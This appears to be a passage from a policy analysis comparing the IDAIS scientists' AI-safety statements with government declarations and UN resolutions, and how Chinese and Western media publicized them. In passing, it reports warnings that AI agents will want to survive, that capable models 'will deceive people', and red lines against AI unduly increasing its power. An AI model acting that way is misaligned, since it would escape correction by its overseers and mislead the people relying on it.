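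Four official texts make the best comparison. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed to the text in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The United States proposed the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March, ten days after the Beijing dialogue ended. China proposed the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), adopted that July with American support. And in February 2025 China signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) in Paris. (The count of 58 countries in Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) is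 probably one too many, since the official list includes Estonia twice.)

None of these texts is a treaty, and neither are the scientists' statements.

| Text | Main request or promise | Human rights | Governments' own misuse of AI | Wording that suits Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Beijing, 2024 | Register powerful models; submit national rules to an international audit | Absent | Partly covered by the red lines | Broad access to AI's benefits |
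| IDAIS Venice, 2024 | Set up an international body to check safety measures | Absent | Partly covered by checks on states' claims | Safety kept apart from geostrategic competition |
| IDAIS Shanghai, 2025 (organizers' summary) | Agree on verifiable red lines and a body to coordinate them | Absent | Absent | AI that stays controllable |
| IDAIS London, 2026 | Test models, delay dangerous releases, protect infrastructure | User privacy only | Left out | United States and China named together |
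| Bletchley, 2023 | Study shared risks; write national policies | Three general mentions | Absent | Policies may follow "national circumstances" |
| US-led UN resolution, 2024 | Help poorer countries use safe AI | Call to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Civilian uses covered, military uses excluded | Room for "distinct national" approaches |
| China-led UN resolution, 2024 | Help poorer countries build AI capacity | General mentions | Military uses excluded | "Non-discriminatory business environment" |
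| Paris, 2025 | Widen access to AI; continue work on safety | General mentions | Military uses excluded | Welcome for the World AI Conference |

### What the scientists ask governments to do

Much of the statement that IDAIS published in March 2024 concerns how to enforce the five red lines from Beijing, which are rules for AI systems. The signatories wanted governments to start registering advanced models and large training runs immediately, so that each government would know about the most powerful AI within its borders and could stop dangerous models from spreading. Developers would have to prove that their systems would not cross a red line. The signatories also asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

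Beijing would find registration much easier to accept than an international audit of Chinese regulations with access to foreign markets at stake. Registration gives a government more control over its companies, which authoritarian governments rarely oppose. No government has promised anything like the audit in the four official texts.

The Venice signatories went further six months later. In the IDAIS statement, they called for research into ways for states to verify one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs, possibly through independent audits or mechanisms built into AI chips. They also wanted states to require developers to give outside auditors access to their staff, systems and records before releasing a model. A secretive government would find these checks uncomfortable, and Washington might too.

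The title of the Venice statement calls AI safety a "global public good". Economists use the term for something that benefits people everywhere, whoever pays for it, such as the eradication of a disease. The phrase creates no obligations, and the signatories mainly used it to argue for cooperation and shared funding. They applied it to AI safety, not to AI itself. This matters because a government that called AI itself a public good could argue that nobody should restrict its access to advanced chips. A careless summary of the Venice statement could seem to support that argument, but the statement itself does not.

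The signatories in Shanghai tried to make the red lines easier to enforce. IDAIS's summary of their statement describes "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. One red line on the older Beijing list forbids AI systems to "unduly" increase their power, and an inspector would have trouble deciding what is undue.

In the text that Tsinghua AIR printed, the London statement calls on governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability at which a model must undergo testing and its release may have to be delayed. They should put these levels into a "legal compact" rather than rely on voluntary promises alone. Each leading jurisdiction would build its own capacity to test models. International cooperation would mostly mean sharing warnings about attacks and coordinating checks on synthetic DNA orders. The statement contains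 no red lines and does not propose a new international body.

Beijing would find this easier to accept than foreign inspections, and it resembles the graded measures that Chinese standards drafters prefer to outright prohibitions. Neither point shows that the Chinese participants got their way. The London signatories expected small groups to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, so they may not have wanted to wait for a new institution.

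The London signatories said that delaying releases was particularly important for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, which lets anyone run the models and makes them impossible to recall. They also wanted developers of such models to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. These requests would heavily affect China, including companies such as DeepSeek. The official texts are milder. The Paris signatories made open models part of their approach, and the China-led UN resolution mentions both benefits and risks but does not call for delayed releases.

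### What governments have promised each other

The countries at Bletchley Park used some of the same language as the scientists but made much weaker promises. They recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they named cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control as concerns. They resolved to study the risks together, support a research network and write policies at home. They also agreed, in two places, that countries might take different approaches based on "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Under these terms, the Chinese government could comply without changing any of its AI rules.

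On the second day of the summit, a smaller group discussed how to test advanced models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and several Western AI companies, but not China or any Chinese company. So Western governments included China in a general declaration but kept it out of the practical work the next day. The scientists, by contrast, work out detailed testing proposals with Chinese colleagues, but they can't admit any government to official talks.

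Both UN resolutions are mainly about economic development. The US-led one covers safety testing and the labelling of AI-generated content, but it presents safe AI largely as a means of reaching the UN's development goals. The China-led one concerns training, infrastructure and technology for poorer countries. Neither contains a warning that people might lose control of AI.

Governments seem to prefer to discuss capacity-building. Before a UN dialogue on AI governance in the summer of 2026, organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups ranked safety first. If dozens of governments have to negotiate a text about extreme risks, it will therefore probably include a lot about access and growth. This helps Beijing,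 which can present itself as the friend of countries that want AI and can't afford it.

### Praise and official phrases

The Beijing, Venice and London statements and the organizers' summary of the Shanghai statement contain no praise for the Chinese government. The Venice signatories did praise governments for two AI summits and for the AI safety institutes that followed. But China had no such institute in September 2024, so most of that praise went to Western governments and their partners.

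It is harder to tell whether the scientists used Beijing's official phrases, because some of them are also ordinary English. Chinese officials often say that AI must remain "under human control". The phrase is in the chair's statement from the 2026 World AI Conference, published by Jiemian. Xi used it at the White House that September, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese title of the IDAIS Shanghai statement also refers to "human control". But the Ditchley signatories had warned in October 2023 that AI might "escape human control altogether". People who worry about this danger have few other ways to describe it, so the overlap is poor evidence that either side borrowed from the other.

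The call for an international body could also look like support for Beijing to a reader who saw only the headlines. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang asked for a global governance framework "as soon as possible", as MIRI notes, and China proposed a global AI cooperation organization, though aisafetychina described the details as vague. The Shanghai signatories had asked for an international body the same month. But the Venice signatories had asked for one ten months earlier, and they wanted it to check whether states adopted safety measures.

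Phrases used mainly by Chinese officials are a better test. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's 2024 declaration contains the phrase "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness", and the 2026 chair's statement refers to securing "the bottom line of security". Neither phrase appears in the English text of the Beijing, Venice or London statements.

The official texts do worse on this test. In the China-led UN resolution, which had more than 140 sponsors, governments called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. A Chinese diplomat can quote that phrase against American restrictions on investment and technology. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support* reports that China's ambassador thanked the United States for its positive role and then strongly criticized a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI.

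The dozens of governments that signed the Paris statement, including Canada, Japan and most of Europe, wrote that they looked forward to the 2025 World AI Conference, a Chinese government event. The mention is in a list of events at the end of the document, and probably few people noticed it, but the IDAIS statements contain no comparable promotion of a Chinese government event.

### Surveillance, censorship and state attackers

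The London, Beijing and Venice statements do not mention censorship or mass surveillance. The signatories came closest in London, when they asked for "appropriate safeguards for user privacy". They needed that clause because they had also asked AI companies to verify the identity of people who use the most dangerous models and to monitor them for misuse. A government could use the same tools to watch what its citizens ask a chatbot.

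The statements differ more on what governments might do with AI. The Beijing red lines apply to everyone. An army that let an AI system carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously would cross one, and so would a state laboratory that used AI to violate the Biological Weapons Convention. By contrast, the London signatories wrote about attacks by "non-state actors" such as terrorists and lone individuals. They noted that the dangerous capabilities used to be concentrated in states but didn't ask states to give any up.

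This is a large omission for a statement about cyberattacks, because GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* reports that government intelligence teams have already documented hostile states using advanced models. It is also convenient for both Washington and Beijing. In May 2026, a month after the London meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. American and Chinese participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks chose the same topic for a collection of essays, Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*.

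The scientists may have chosen the topic because agreement on it is possible. Two governments that hack each other can still both want to stop a terrorist from shutting down a hospital. But anyone who reads only the London statement would think the danger comes from people outside government, and that impression benefits the Chinese government as much as the American one.

The official texts have similar gaps. Military uses are outside the scope of both UN resolutions and the Paris statement. The words "surveillance" and "censorship" do not appear in the Bletchley Declaration, the Paris statement or the China-led resolution.

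On human rights, though, the US-led resolution contains a sentence much stronger than anything in the IDAIS statements. In paragraph 5, the General Assembly called on all member states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. China let the resolution pass without a vote. The paragraph doesn't name a country or a practice, but critics of Chinese surveillance can quote it to Chinese diplomats, which they can't do with any sentence in the IDAIS statements from Venice or London.

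Western negotiators gain something from a clause as specific as paragraph 5, but very little from adding the phrase "human rights" to a list. China put several general references to human rights into its own UN resolution, including "full respect, promotion and protection of human rights". If a government can propose that language and change nothing at home, proposing it helps its reputation more than its citizens. A statement that doesn't mention human rights at least doesn't give Beijing that kind of cover.

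### The London statement in two languages

Near its end, the English version of the London statement warns that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. The Chinese version, on the same Tsinghua AIR page, gives the figures as hundreds of billions of dollars (数千亿美元) and tens of millions of lives (数千万条生命).

The likeliest cause is a slip in translation. Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand (万) and a hundred million (亿), so translators from English have to regroup the zeros:

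- "Trillions" would be 数万亿, or several times ten thousand times a hundred million. The Chinese text has 千 (thousand) in place of 万 (ten thousand), which makes the sum ten times too small.
- "Millions" would be 数百万, or several hundred times ten thousand. The Chinese text has 千 (thousand) in place of 百 (hundred), which makes the number ten times too large.

Each error is a single character, so these may be typos, or the translator might have worked from an earlier draft with different figures. Censorship is an unlikely explanation, because someone trying to make the statement less alarming for Chinese readers would probably not have multiplied the lives at risk by ten. The Chinese version is also gloomier elsewhere. It says that some damage is now hard to avoid, while the English says that it is "now likely".

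The footnotes on non-state actors could matter more, since only the Chinese definition depends on government authorization. Most attackers fall under both definitions or neither, but the two differ if a government hires a private company to break into a foreign power grid. The English definition covers the company because it is a non-governmental entity. The Chinese definition excludes it because it has a government's authorization, so any state that uses private hackers would prefer the Chinese footnote.

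The English and Chinese versions also differ in their main recommendation. In English, the signatories want states to "commit to prevention efforts", while in Chinese they want states to commit to working *together* on prevention (共同努力). A government could satisfy the English sentence by acting alone, but the Chinese one requires cooperation, which Beijing keeps asking of Washington. Tsinghua IIIS's English summary of the statement says "coordinated prevention efforts", which is closer to the Chinese. This difference looks more political than the muddled numbers. But the English text also says that leading AI jurisdictions have a responsibility for coordination, so the foreign signatories did endorse cooperation, and the Chinese version mainly gives it more emphasis.

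The first IDAIS statement also differs between English and Chinese. In the two versions published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the English "global public good" became "common interest" (共同利益) in Chinese. The Chinese translation of the later Venice statement used the proper economic term. The request that AI systems follow "appropriate norms and values" became a request that they follow social norms and values. Chinese regulators already require chatbots to respect "core socialist values", and an official could cite the Chinese sentence in support of that requirement. The English wording also allows that reading, because "appropriate" is undefined.

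These differences suggest that nobody compared the versions carefully before publication. They don't show that Chinese officials changed the text, or that the foreign signatories knew about the differences. Changes that all favored Beijing would be more suspicious, but the ones in these two statements don't. Tsinghua AIR calls the English text of the London statement the original and the Chinese an official translation, so a signatory could reasonably say that they signed the English version. But few Chinese readers will check the English, and their opinion of the government depends on the version they read.

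### Two accounts of one summit

This problem is bigger when governments publish separate readouts and no joint text. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed to use that term instead of AI. Trump said he disliked the word "artificial" because it makes the technology sound fake. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes the Chinese readout as a single page with few details.

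The White House could announce what Xi had agreed to without showing anyone his signature, and some of the press accepted it. This matters much more than the name itself. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported the agreement on the name as fact. Beijing had made the same kind of announcement about Trump in May.

The gap was larger after a meeting in Shenzhen that November. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. As quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. The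 quotation doesn't mention the military.

The two presidents apparently discussed military AI, which the Paris statement and both UN resolutions exclude, but the public has no firm commitment to hold them to. Either government can deny or reinterpret the agreement.

Governments can each describe a meeting in their own readout, but IDAIS signatories share one text. Anyone can check what Bengio signed, so the Chinese government can't attribute a new promise to him. Separate readouts are therefore better for a government that wants to keep its distance from Beijing, and a signed text is better for a scientist who doesn't trust either government to report the conversation fairly.

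### Texts with both governments and scientists behind them

The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report fall between scientists' statements and declarations signed by governments. A government organized the work on each and scientists contributed the expertise, but no state signed either one as a declaration.

Singapore hosted a scientific exchange in May 2026 that led to the latest version of its consensus. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists participants from Fudan and Zhejiang universities, the Chinese company Huawei, and Japan's AI Safety Institute. One of them, Pan Xudong of Fudan, had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai the year before. The stated purpose was to get companies and governments to invest more in safety research. Governments have much less to disagree about in a request for money than in the Venice statement's plans for verification and penalties.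 The host probably gains most of the prestige. China gains a little from having its experts at a meeting run by another government, but the text contains few political phrases for it to quote.

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Its secretariat is based in Britain's AI Security Institute, and its advisory panel has members from the countries that took part in the 2023 summit, which included China, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The 2026 edition reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do and how it could cause harm. It recommends combining several safeguards, including tests for dangerous capabilities and incident reporting.

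China's place on the panel is recognition that it is one of the countries that matter in AI safety. Because the panel is part of a Western government's project, this recognition is more official than anything IDAIS can offer. But China's place is one of many, and a review of evidence endorses very little about how China governs AI. The Report may be the safer choice for a scientist who mainly wants Chinese and Western experts to accept the same facts. It would not help someone who wants Chinese experts to endorse an international audit of their own country's rules, as they did in Beijing.

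## How China and the West publicized the statements

Chinese officials and state media seem to have publicized the July 2025 World AI Conference far more than any IDAIS statement. Chinese reports on the statements mostly repeat the scientists' warnings and name the most famous signatories. The clearest claim that the statements were useful to the Chinese government comes from the IDAIS organizers' own press release.

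Ten web searches, six in Chinese, found only one central state outlet that reported an IDAIS statement as news: Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the Global Times. China Daily also mentioned the red lines in 2025, when Russell spoke in Hong Kong. The searches did not include the archives of Xinhua, People's Daily or CGTN, and search engines miss much of what appears on WeChat and television. The searches also did not cover how Chinese outlets reported China's signing at Bletchley and Paris, which would be the fairest comparison. The lack of coverage found therefore doesn't prove that Beijing limited publicity for the statements.

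### Who reported each statement

Chinese reports on IDAIS came mainly from Tsinghua University, and the organizers wrote much of this publicity themselves. After the Venice meeting, Tsinghua's AI industry institute posted one item in Chinese and one in English on the same day. It reprinted the Chinese item from the Safe AI Forum's WeChat account. The English item, Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), repeats the organizers' announcement almost word for word.

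| Meeting | Date of report | Publisher | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley | 31 October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy |
| Beijing | 17 March 2024 | FAR.AI | *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* |
| Beijing | By 18 March 2024 | Financial Times | Chinese and western scientists identify "red lines" on AI risks |
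| Beijing | March 2024 | Silicon UK | AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI "Red Lines" |
| Venice | September 2024 | FAR.AI | *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* |
| Venice | 18 September 2024 | Tsinghua AIR | Western and Chinese scientists: AI safety a "global public good", global cooperation urgently needed |
| Shanghai | 28 July 2025 | Yicai Global | "AI Godfather" Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC in Shanghai |
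| Shanghai | 29 July 2025 | Huanqiu | Hinton, Yao and other scientists: keep advanced AI aligned and under human control (translated and shortened) |
| London | 27 May 2026 | Tsinghua AIR | Bengio, Yao, Zhang: prevent AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm (translated and shortened) |
| London | 3 June 2026 | Tsinghua IIIS | Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration |

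The Financial Times and Silicon UK put China and the West in their headlines because they considered the agreement between people from rival countries to be the news. Chinese-language editors named individuals instead. Tsinghua's Chinese headlines for Venice and London both begin with Bengio, Yao and Zhang, the last two of whom are Tsinghua professors. Western readers who see only the headline learn that China is a partner in AI safety, which is the kind of recognition that critics worry about. The Chinese headlines place Tsinghua's professors alongside a Turing Award winner from Canada, which benefits Tsinghua more than the government.

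Tsinghua had done the same after the first meeting, which it dates to 18–20 October 2023. Its Chinese account gives each signatory's distinctions before the name. It describes Bengio as one of the three giants of deep learning, Russell as the author of the standard AI textbook, and Dawn Song as the most-cited scholar in AI security and privacy. HongJiang Zhang's distinctions include a visiting professorship at Tsinghua.

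Western reports on the Beijing meeting emphasized the comparison with the Cold War, which the signatories had made themselves. The Financial Times put it in its first sentence. On Slashdot (2024), a discussion site popular with programmers, commenters on the story were soon arguing about whether nuclear deterrence had ever worked. This is only one thread, but it suggests that readers can easily discuss a joint statement without forming any opinion of the Chinese government.

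Coverage of the Venice meeting also gave Beijing little to use. In the New York Times, Tobin quoted Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute, who was not part of the meeting, as saying that "nobody knows what the future of A.I. looks like". Futurism described the statement as rather vague about the risks, but welcomed dialogue in the face of a "coming militarized AI race" between the two countries. Neither passage credits Chinese policy.

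Tsinghua AIR published its notice of the London meeting more than five weeks after the meeting ended. It was unusually open in printing the whole statement, in both Chinese and English. Neither the notice nor the English item that followed a week later mentions Xi Jinping, the Party or any Chinese policy. This suggests that the government was not trying to use the London statement as an endorsement, since it could easily have done so on a state university's website.

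### The Shanghai dialogue and the World AI Conference

The Shanghai meeting is the best test of whether Beijing uses the dialogues, because it ended on 25 July 2025, the day before WAIC opened in the same city. WAIC is a government event. Speakers at a briefing on 10 July included the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs and officials from the economic planner and the industry ministry, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025). Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, as he had the year before.

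Several IDAIS signatories went straight from the dialogue to WAIC. Hinton and Bengio gave keynote speeches at its main forum, where Yao, Russell and Hadfield sat on a panel with Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory had just co-hosted the dialogue. Xue Lan spoke at a safety session that afternoon.

Despite this overlap, no official seems to have publicly linked the two events. Concordia AI linked them in its newsletter, aisafetychina, which described the dialogue as taking place "on the sidelines of WAIC". Concordia's head, Brian Tse, had signed the statement. Yicai Global, part of a state-owned media group in Shanghai, mentioned the statement in an article about Hinton's WAIC speech, which was mainly about his warning that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them.

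Huanqiu published its report on the dialogue the day after WAIC closed and did not mention the conference. It named the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute first among the three hosts, ahead of the Safe AI Forum, which may have made the meeting look more Chinese than it was. Otherwise, the report was close to what the organizers would have written. Huanqiu warned that AI systems smarter than people might escape human control or fall into criminal hands, with catastrophic results. It also recalled the 2024 "Beijing Consensus," which it compared to the tightening headband that keeps the Monkey King obedient in the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*. It did not credit the Chinese government for any of this.

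By contrast, state media and officials used WAIC to credit the government, sometimes with foreigners' help. In People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, He Yin (2025) called the conference "a major step" in advancing the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi had proposed. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) begins with a new centre for AI governance, which it describes as rooted in "China's practical experience".

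The clearest use of foreign approval is in a Chinese report on the safety session, published by the cybersecurity news site Secrss (2025). It lists Hinton, Yao, Bengio and the American computer scientist David Patterson among those present, then claims that the international experts at the conference highly praised China's promotion of voluntary safety commitments by its leading AI companies. It doesn't identify which experts gave this praise or quote any of them. CAICT, the government institute that manages the commitments, probably wrote the report, since the text describes the institute's plans so closely.

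The evidence doesn't fully support that praise. In its newsletter, Concordia called the companies' disclosures about carrying out their commitments "relatively generic". A Chinese reader could still conclude that Hinton and Bengio had approved China's system. The two men's presence in the audience was enough to give that impression, so CAICT didn't need the IDAIS statement, which two of its employees had signed.

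Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre under China's economic planner, also claimed credit for the government at the same session. He said that Chinese institutions had set up CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, "with the support of the government". According to aisafetychina, no official had publicly confirmed this before.

State media can also claim agreement without a signed text. China Daily's *Global efforts on AI governance stressed* (2025) begins by reporting that experts "from home and abroad" reached a consensus at WAIC to coordinate on AI governance. Readers might confuse this with the Shanghai Consensus, the scientists' statement, whose signatories and requests are public. The newspaper can describe an unsigned consensus of unnamed experts however it likes, because readers have no signed text to check.

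### Li Qiang's public good and the scientists'

The Venice signatories had called AI *safety* a global public good. Ten months later, Li opened WAIC with a speech that treated AI *itself* as one, which is the version Beijing can use against export controls. *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025), from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, lists his three proposals: wider access to AI's benefits, more cooperation on innovation and stronger joint governance. Geopolitechs' *2025 world artificial intelligence* (2025) also identifies the speech's theme as treating AI as a public good.

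There is no sign that Li took the phrase from the scientists. Chinese officials had been calling for wider access to AI for years, and he does not cite IDAIS in any of the accounts of his speech. Still, a careless journalist could confuse his use of the phrase with theirs, so the signatories have good reason to repeat the word "safety" whenever they use it.

Li also benefited from timing. *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025), in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, contrasted his appeal with the "aggressive low-regulation strategy" that Trump had announced days earlier. Among readers in countries deciding whose AI rules to follow, that contrast probably did more for China's reputation than a scientists' statement could. WIPO wrote of China's "strong commitment to global AI governance". Li drew both responses as a head of government, without a co-signature from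 Hinton.

### Meetings with officials

IDAIS says its participants presented their statements to senior officials after both the Beijing and Shanghai talks, but it does not name the officials. No Chinese account of the Beijing meeting has turned up. If officials did express enthusiasm there in March 2024, they apparently did not do so publicly, so their remarks had no standing outside the meeting and they could have denied them later.

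Officials publicized Hinton's meetings in Shanghai. On 24 July he met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the Party's 24-person top body. Yao also attended, as did the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie of Microsoft. Later, during WAIC, Hinton met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology.

The Chen meeting may not be the one that IDAIS describes. Schmidt and Mundie did not sign the Shanghai statement, and IDAIS says the scientists met officials and technology executives after their technical discussions. The city's account doesn't mention a consensus statement. But the scientists could have had a draft ready by the third day and given Chen a copy, so outsiders can't rule out that it was the same meeting.

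The city's English summary of the meeting is the most flattering official item to involve an IDAIS signatory. According to the Shanghai government, Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and the other guests praised the city's progress in AI, including its "governance mechanisms". In the official account quoted by aisafetychina, the guests also said that AI's "opportunities come with challenges" and that progress "must be balanced with safety". The English summary includes the praise but omits both of these remarks.

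This could be routine shortening of a dull text. Hosts often report that their guests were impressed, and Hinton may have said something polite that an official then embellished. But it still fits the critics' description of how a government uses a scientist's reputation for its own benefit.

The science ministry treated Hinton more fairly, reporting his statement that AI "poses multiple safety risks and must remain under human control" alongside Long's assurance that China takes both development and safety seriously. Neither account specifies which risks Hinton discussed, though he talked mainly about losing control of AI in his speeches that week.

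The Shanghai Municipal Government continued to use Hinton's name and picture. Its *Recap* (2025) reprints the photograph of him with Chen in a list of the leadership's international exchanges that week. Its *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) shows him on stage with Zhou Bowen, and its *What can we learn from AI empowerment* (2025) puts his picture beside those of Yao, Mundie and Bengio as "pioneers" who shared their insights.

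Hinton's case also helps separate the effect of signing a statement from the effect of visiting China. He signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and the organizers named him among the attendees. But aisafetychina thinks his 2025 trip to Shanghai was his first to China. If so, he attended the Beijing meeting remotely or not at all. His signature brought no known photograph or official account, while his visit brought at least two meetings with senior officials and a week of publicity.

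The comparison is imperfect because Hinton won his Nobel Prize between the two meetings, which made him more useful to hosts, and because Shanghai had a conference to promote in 2025. Even so, a scientist who worries about flattering Beijing probably runs a greater risk of doing so by accepting an official's invitation than by signing a list of red lines at home.

### How Beijing publicizes talks between governments

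The Chinese government published its account much faster after an official dialogue with Britain. The talks took place in Beijing on 20 May 2025, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released the account at 11:55 p.m. the same day. *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names the two officials who led the talks and lists the ministries on each side, including the British Cabinet Office.

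Britain had not published its own account of the meeting when Concordia AI wrote about it, so for some time the only public record of what Britain had agreed to was China's. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) summarizes the Chinese account, which says both sides supported the "healthy, safe, and orderly development" of AI, more help for developing countries and further practical cooperation. Chinese officials often use the words "healthy" and "orderly", though British diplomats may have accepted them willingly.

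Several days before the dialogue, China's ambassador in London spoke of the urgent need to cooperate on AI and warned that "some in the UK" were in danger of stretching national security too far. A government can cite an official dialogue as evidence that such worries are exaggerated. It could also cite a scientists' meeting, but a cabinet office has more authority on national security than a computer scientist does.

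Chinese institutions can also present themselves at official summits. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that leading Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA at the Paris summit in February 2025, in front of governments that were about to sign or refuse the summit's statement. No IDAIS meeting has hosted the launch of a government-backed body.

The state press missed a good opportunity to cite the dialogues in September 2026, when, as Xi arrived in the United States, China Daily asked two researchers at Tsinghua's security centre about cooperation on AI risks. In *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao named cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents as dangers the two countries share. The article doesn't mention IDAIS, although the London signatories had warned of the same dangers five months earlier and the centre's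 founding chair, Fu Ying, has signed three IDAIS statements. The second researcher, Zhou Bo, praised China's support for open-source AI and its help for poorer countries.

An editor who wanted to show that the world's best scientists shared China's concerns could have added a sentence about the London statement. The editor may never have heard of it, or it may have been of little use at a summit meant to show two presidents dealing with each other.

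China Daily cites Western scientists when their work supports what Beijing is asking for. Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, reported on a seminar in Washington about the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. In her introduction, she presents an "urgent need for stronger international coordination" as the central theme, although the report is mostly a review of research. Coordination was one of the subjects, so the summary isn't false. It shows that Chinese state media can use Bengio's authority whether or not he signs anything with Chinese colleagues.

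State media also publish extinction warnings that Chinese scientists make without foreign co-signatories. In July 2023, three months before the first dialogue, the Global Times published Zeng Yi's speech to the UN Security Council, in which he said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term.

### Western advocates and the Chinese names

The organizers have done the most to advertise official Chinese interest in the dialogues. They publicized the officials' enthusiasm in Beijing and Ya-Qin Zhang's claim that China's government, among others, had used the statements in making policy. They have good reason to do so, because donors want to know that the meetings have some effect and sceptics in Washington want to know whether anyone in Beijing is listening. But Zhang's claim also presents the Chinese government as one that takes scientific advice about extreme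 risks, and it includes no example of a policy that the statements changed.

The Forum keeps up these contacts between meetings. On 6 March 2026 its director, Fynn Heide, and his colleagues visited Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua, where experts from CnAISDA and CAICT joined the discussion, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026). Heide also took a delegation to Yao's AI college at Tsinghua that month. Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that an event involving the Forum had contributed "valuable academic and policy consensus" to a global framework for governing AI. Such visits give the universities some prestige and the Forum access to people who know the regulators.

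Chinese advocates use Western names in the same way. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Brian Tse urged the international community to define red lines and offered two models, the Bletchley Declaration and the Beijing dialogue. Concordia AI's text of his remarks describes the dialogue as "attended by Yoshua Bengio and other top AI scientists". It names no Chinese signatory, presumably because Bengio was the name an international audience would know. The passage doesn't credit the Chinese government with the idea of red lines.

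Some Western participants have treated the agreement itself as encouraging. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who signed in Beijing, said he had found "remarkable agreement" about AI safety there. He was able to learn what the people in the room thought, but the organizers had invited people willing to spend two days discussing extreme risks. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what other Chinese scientists think, and even weaker evidence of what the Politburo thinks.

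In its memo, MIRI tries to show that China wants to coordinate on AI, but none of the memo's thirteen entries or nineteen footnotes mentions IDAIS. Seven entries cite Chinese officials or official bodies, one cites the Bletchley Declaration, and the other five concern scholars or their association, CnAISDA. MIRI mentions that Zeng signed two other open letters on AI risk but not that he signed three of the IDAIS statements. For Yao, it quotes his 2025 warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

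When MIRI, an American organization, argued that China was willing to cooperate, it relied mainly on Chinese government statements and a declaration that governments had signed. The IDAIS statements would have suited its purpose, and MIRI may simply have preferred shorter, blunter quotations. But if Western advocates generally argue this way, the scientists' signatures contribute less to their case than critics might expect.

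The official quotations can also mislead. MIRI quotes Li's call at WAIC for "a global AI governance framework that has broad consensus", which an American reader will probably take, out of context, as a response to dangerous AI. Li said that people should always control AI, but he also devoted much of the speech to access and innovation, and Concordia wrote in its newsletter that the published summary contained little new on safety. Xi's 2026 remark about forestalling loss of control is much better evidence of concern about dangerous AI, because it refers to the danger explicitly.

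AI Frontiers points to evidence that is harder to fake than a signature, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of models for dangerous capabilities. The tests covered risks similar to those studied by researchers in the United States and Britain, and used software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked on the similarity. Two researchers from the laboratory had signed the Shanghai statement, but unlike signing, the tests required the laboratory to spend time and money.

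### Kyle Chan's objection

Chan wrote his article in September 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development. American companies won't slow down unless China does too, and Chan thinks supporters of a slowdown misjudge what China fears.

Chan's explanation starts with computing power. Leading American companies expect AI to speed up its own development, perhaps soon, and some of their staff fear that people will then lose control of it. Chinese companies are also working on AI that can do this, but they have fewer advanced chips and think it is a long way off. Because they believe that they are behind and that the danger is distant, they have little reason to stop. He says Chinese policymakers seem to agree with the companies, so they worry more about supply chains and about getting AI into the rest of the economy.

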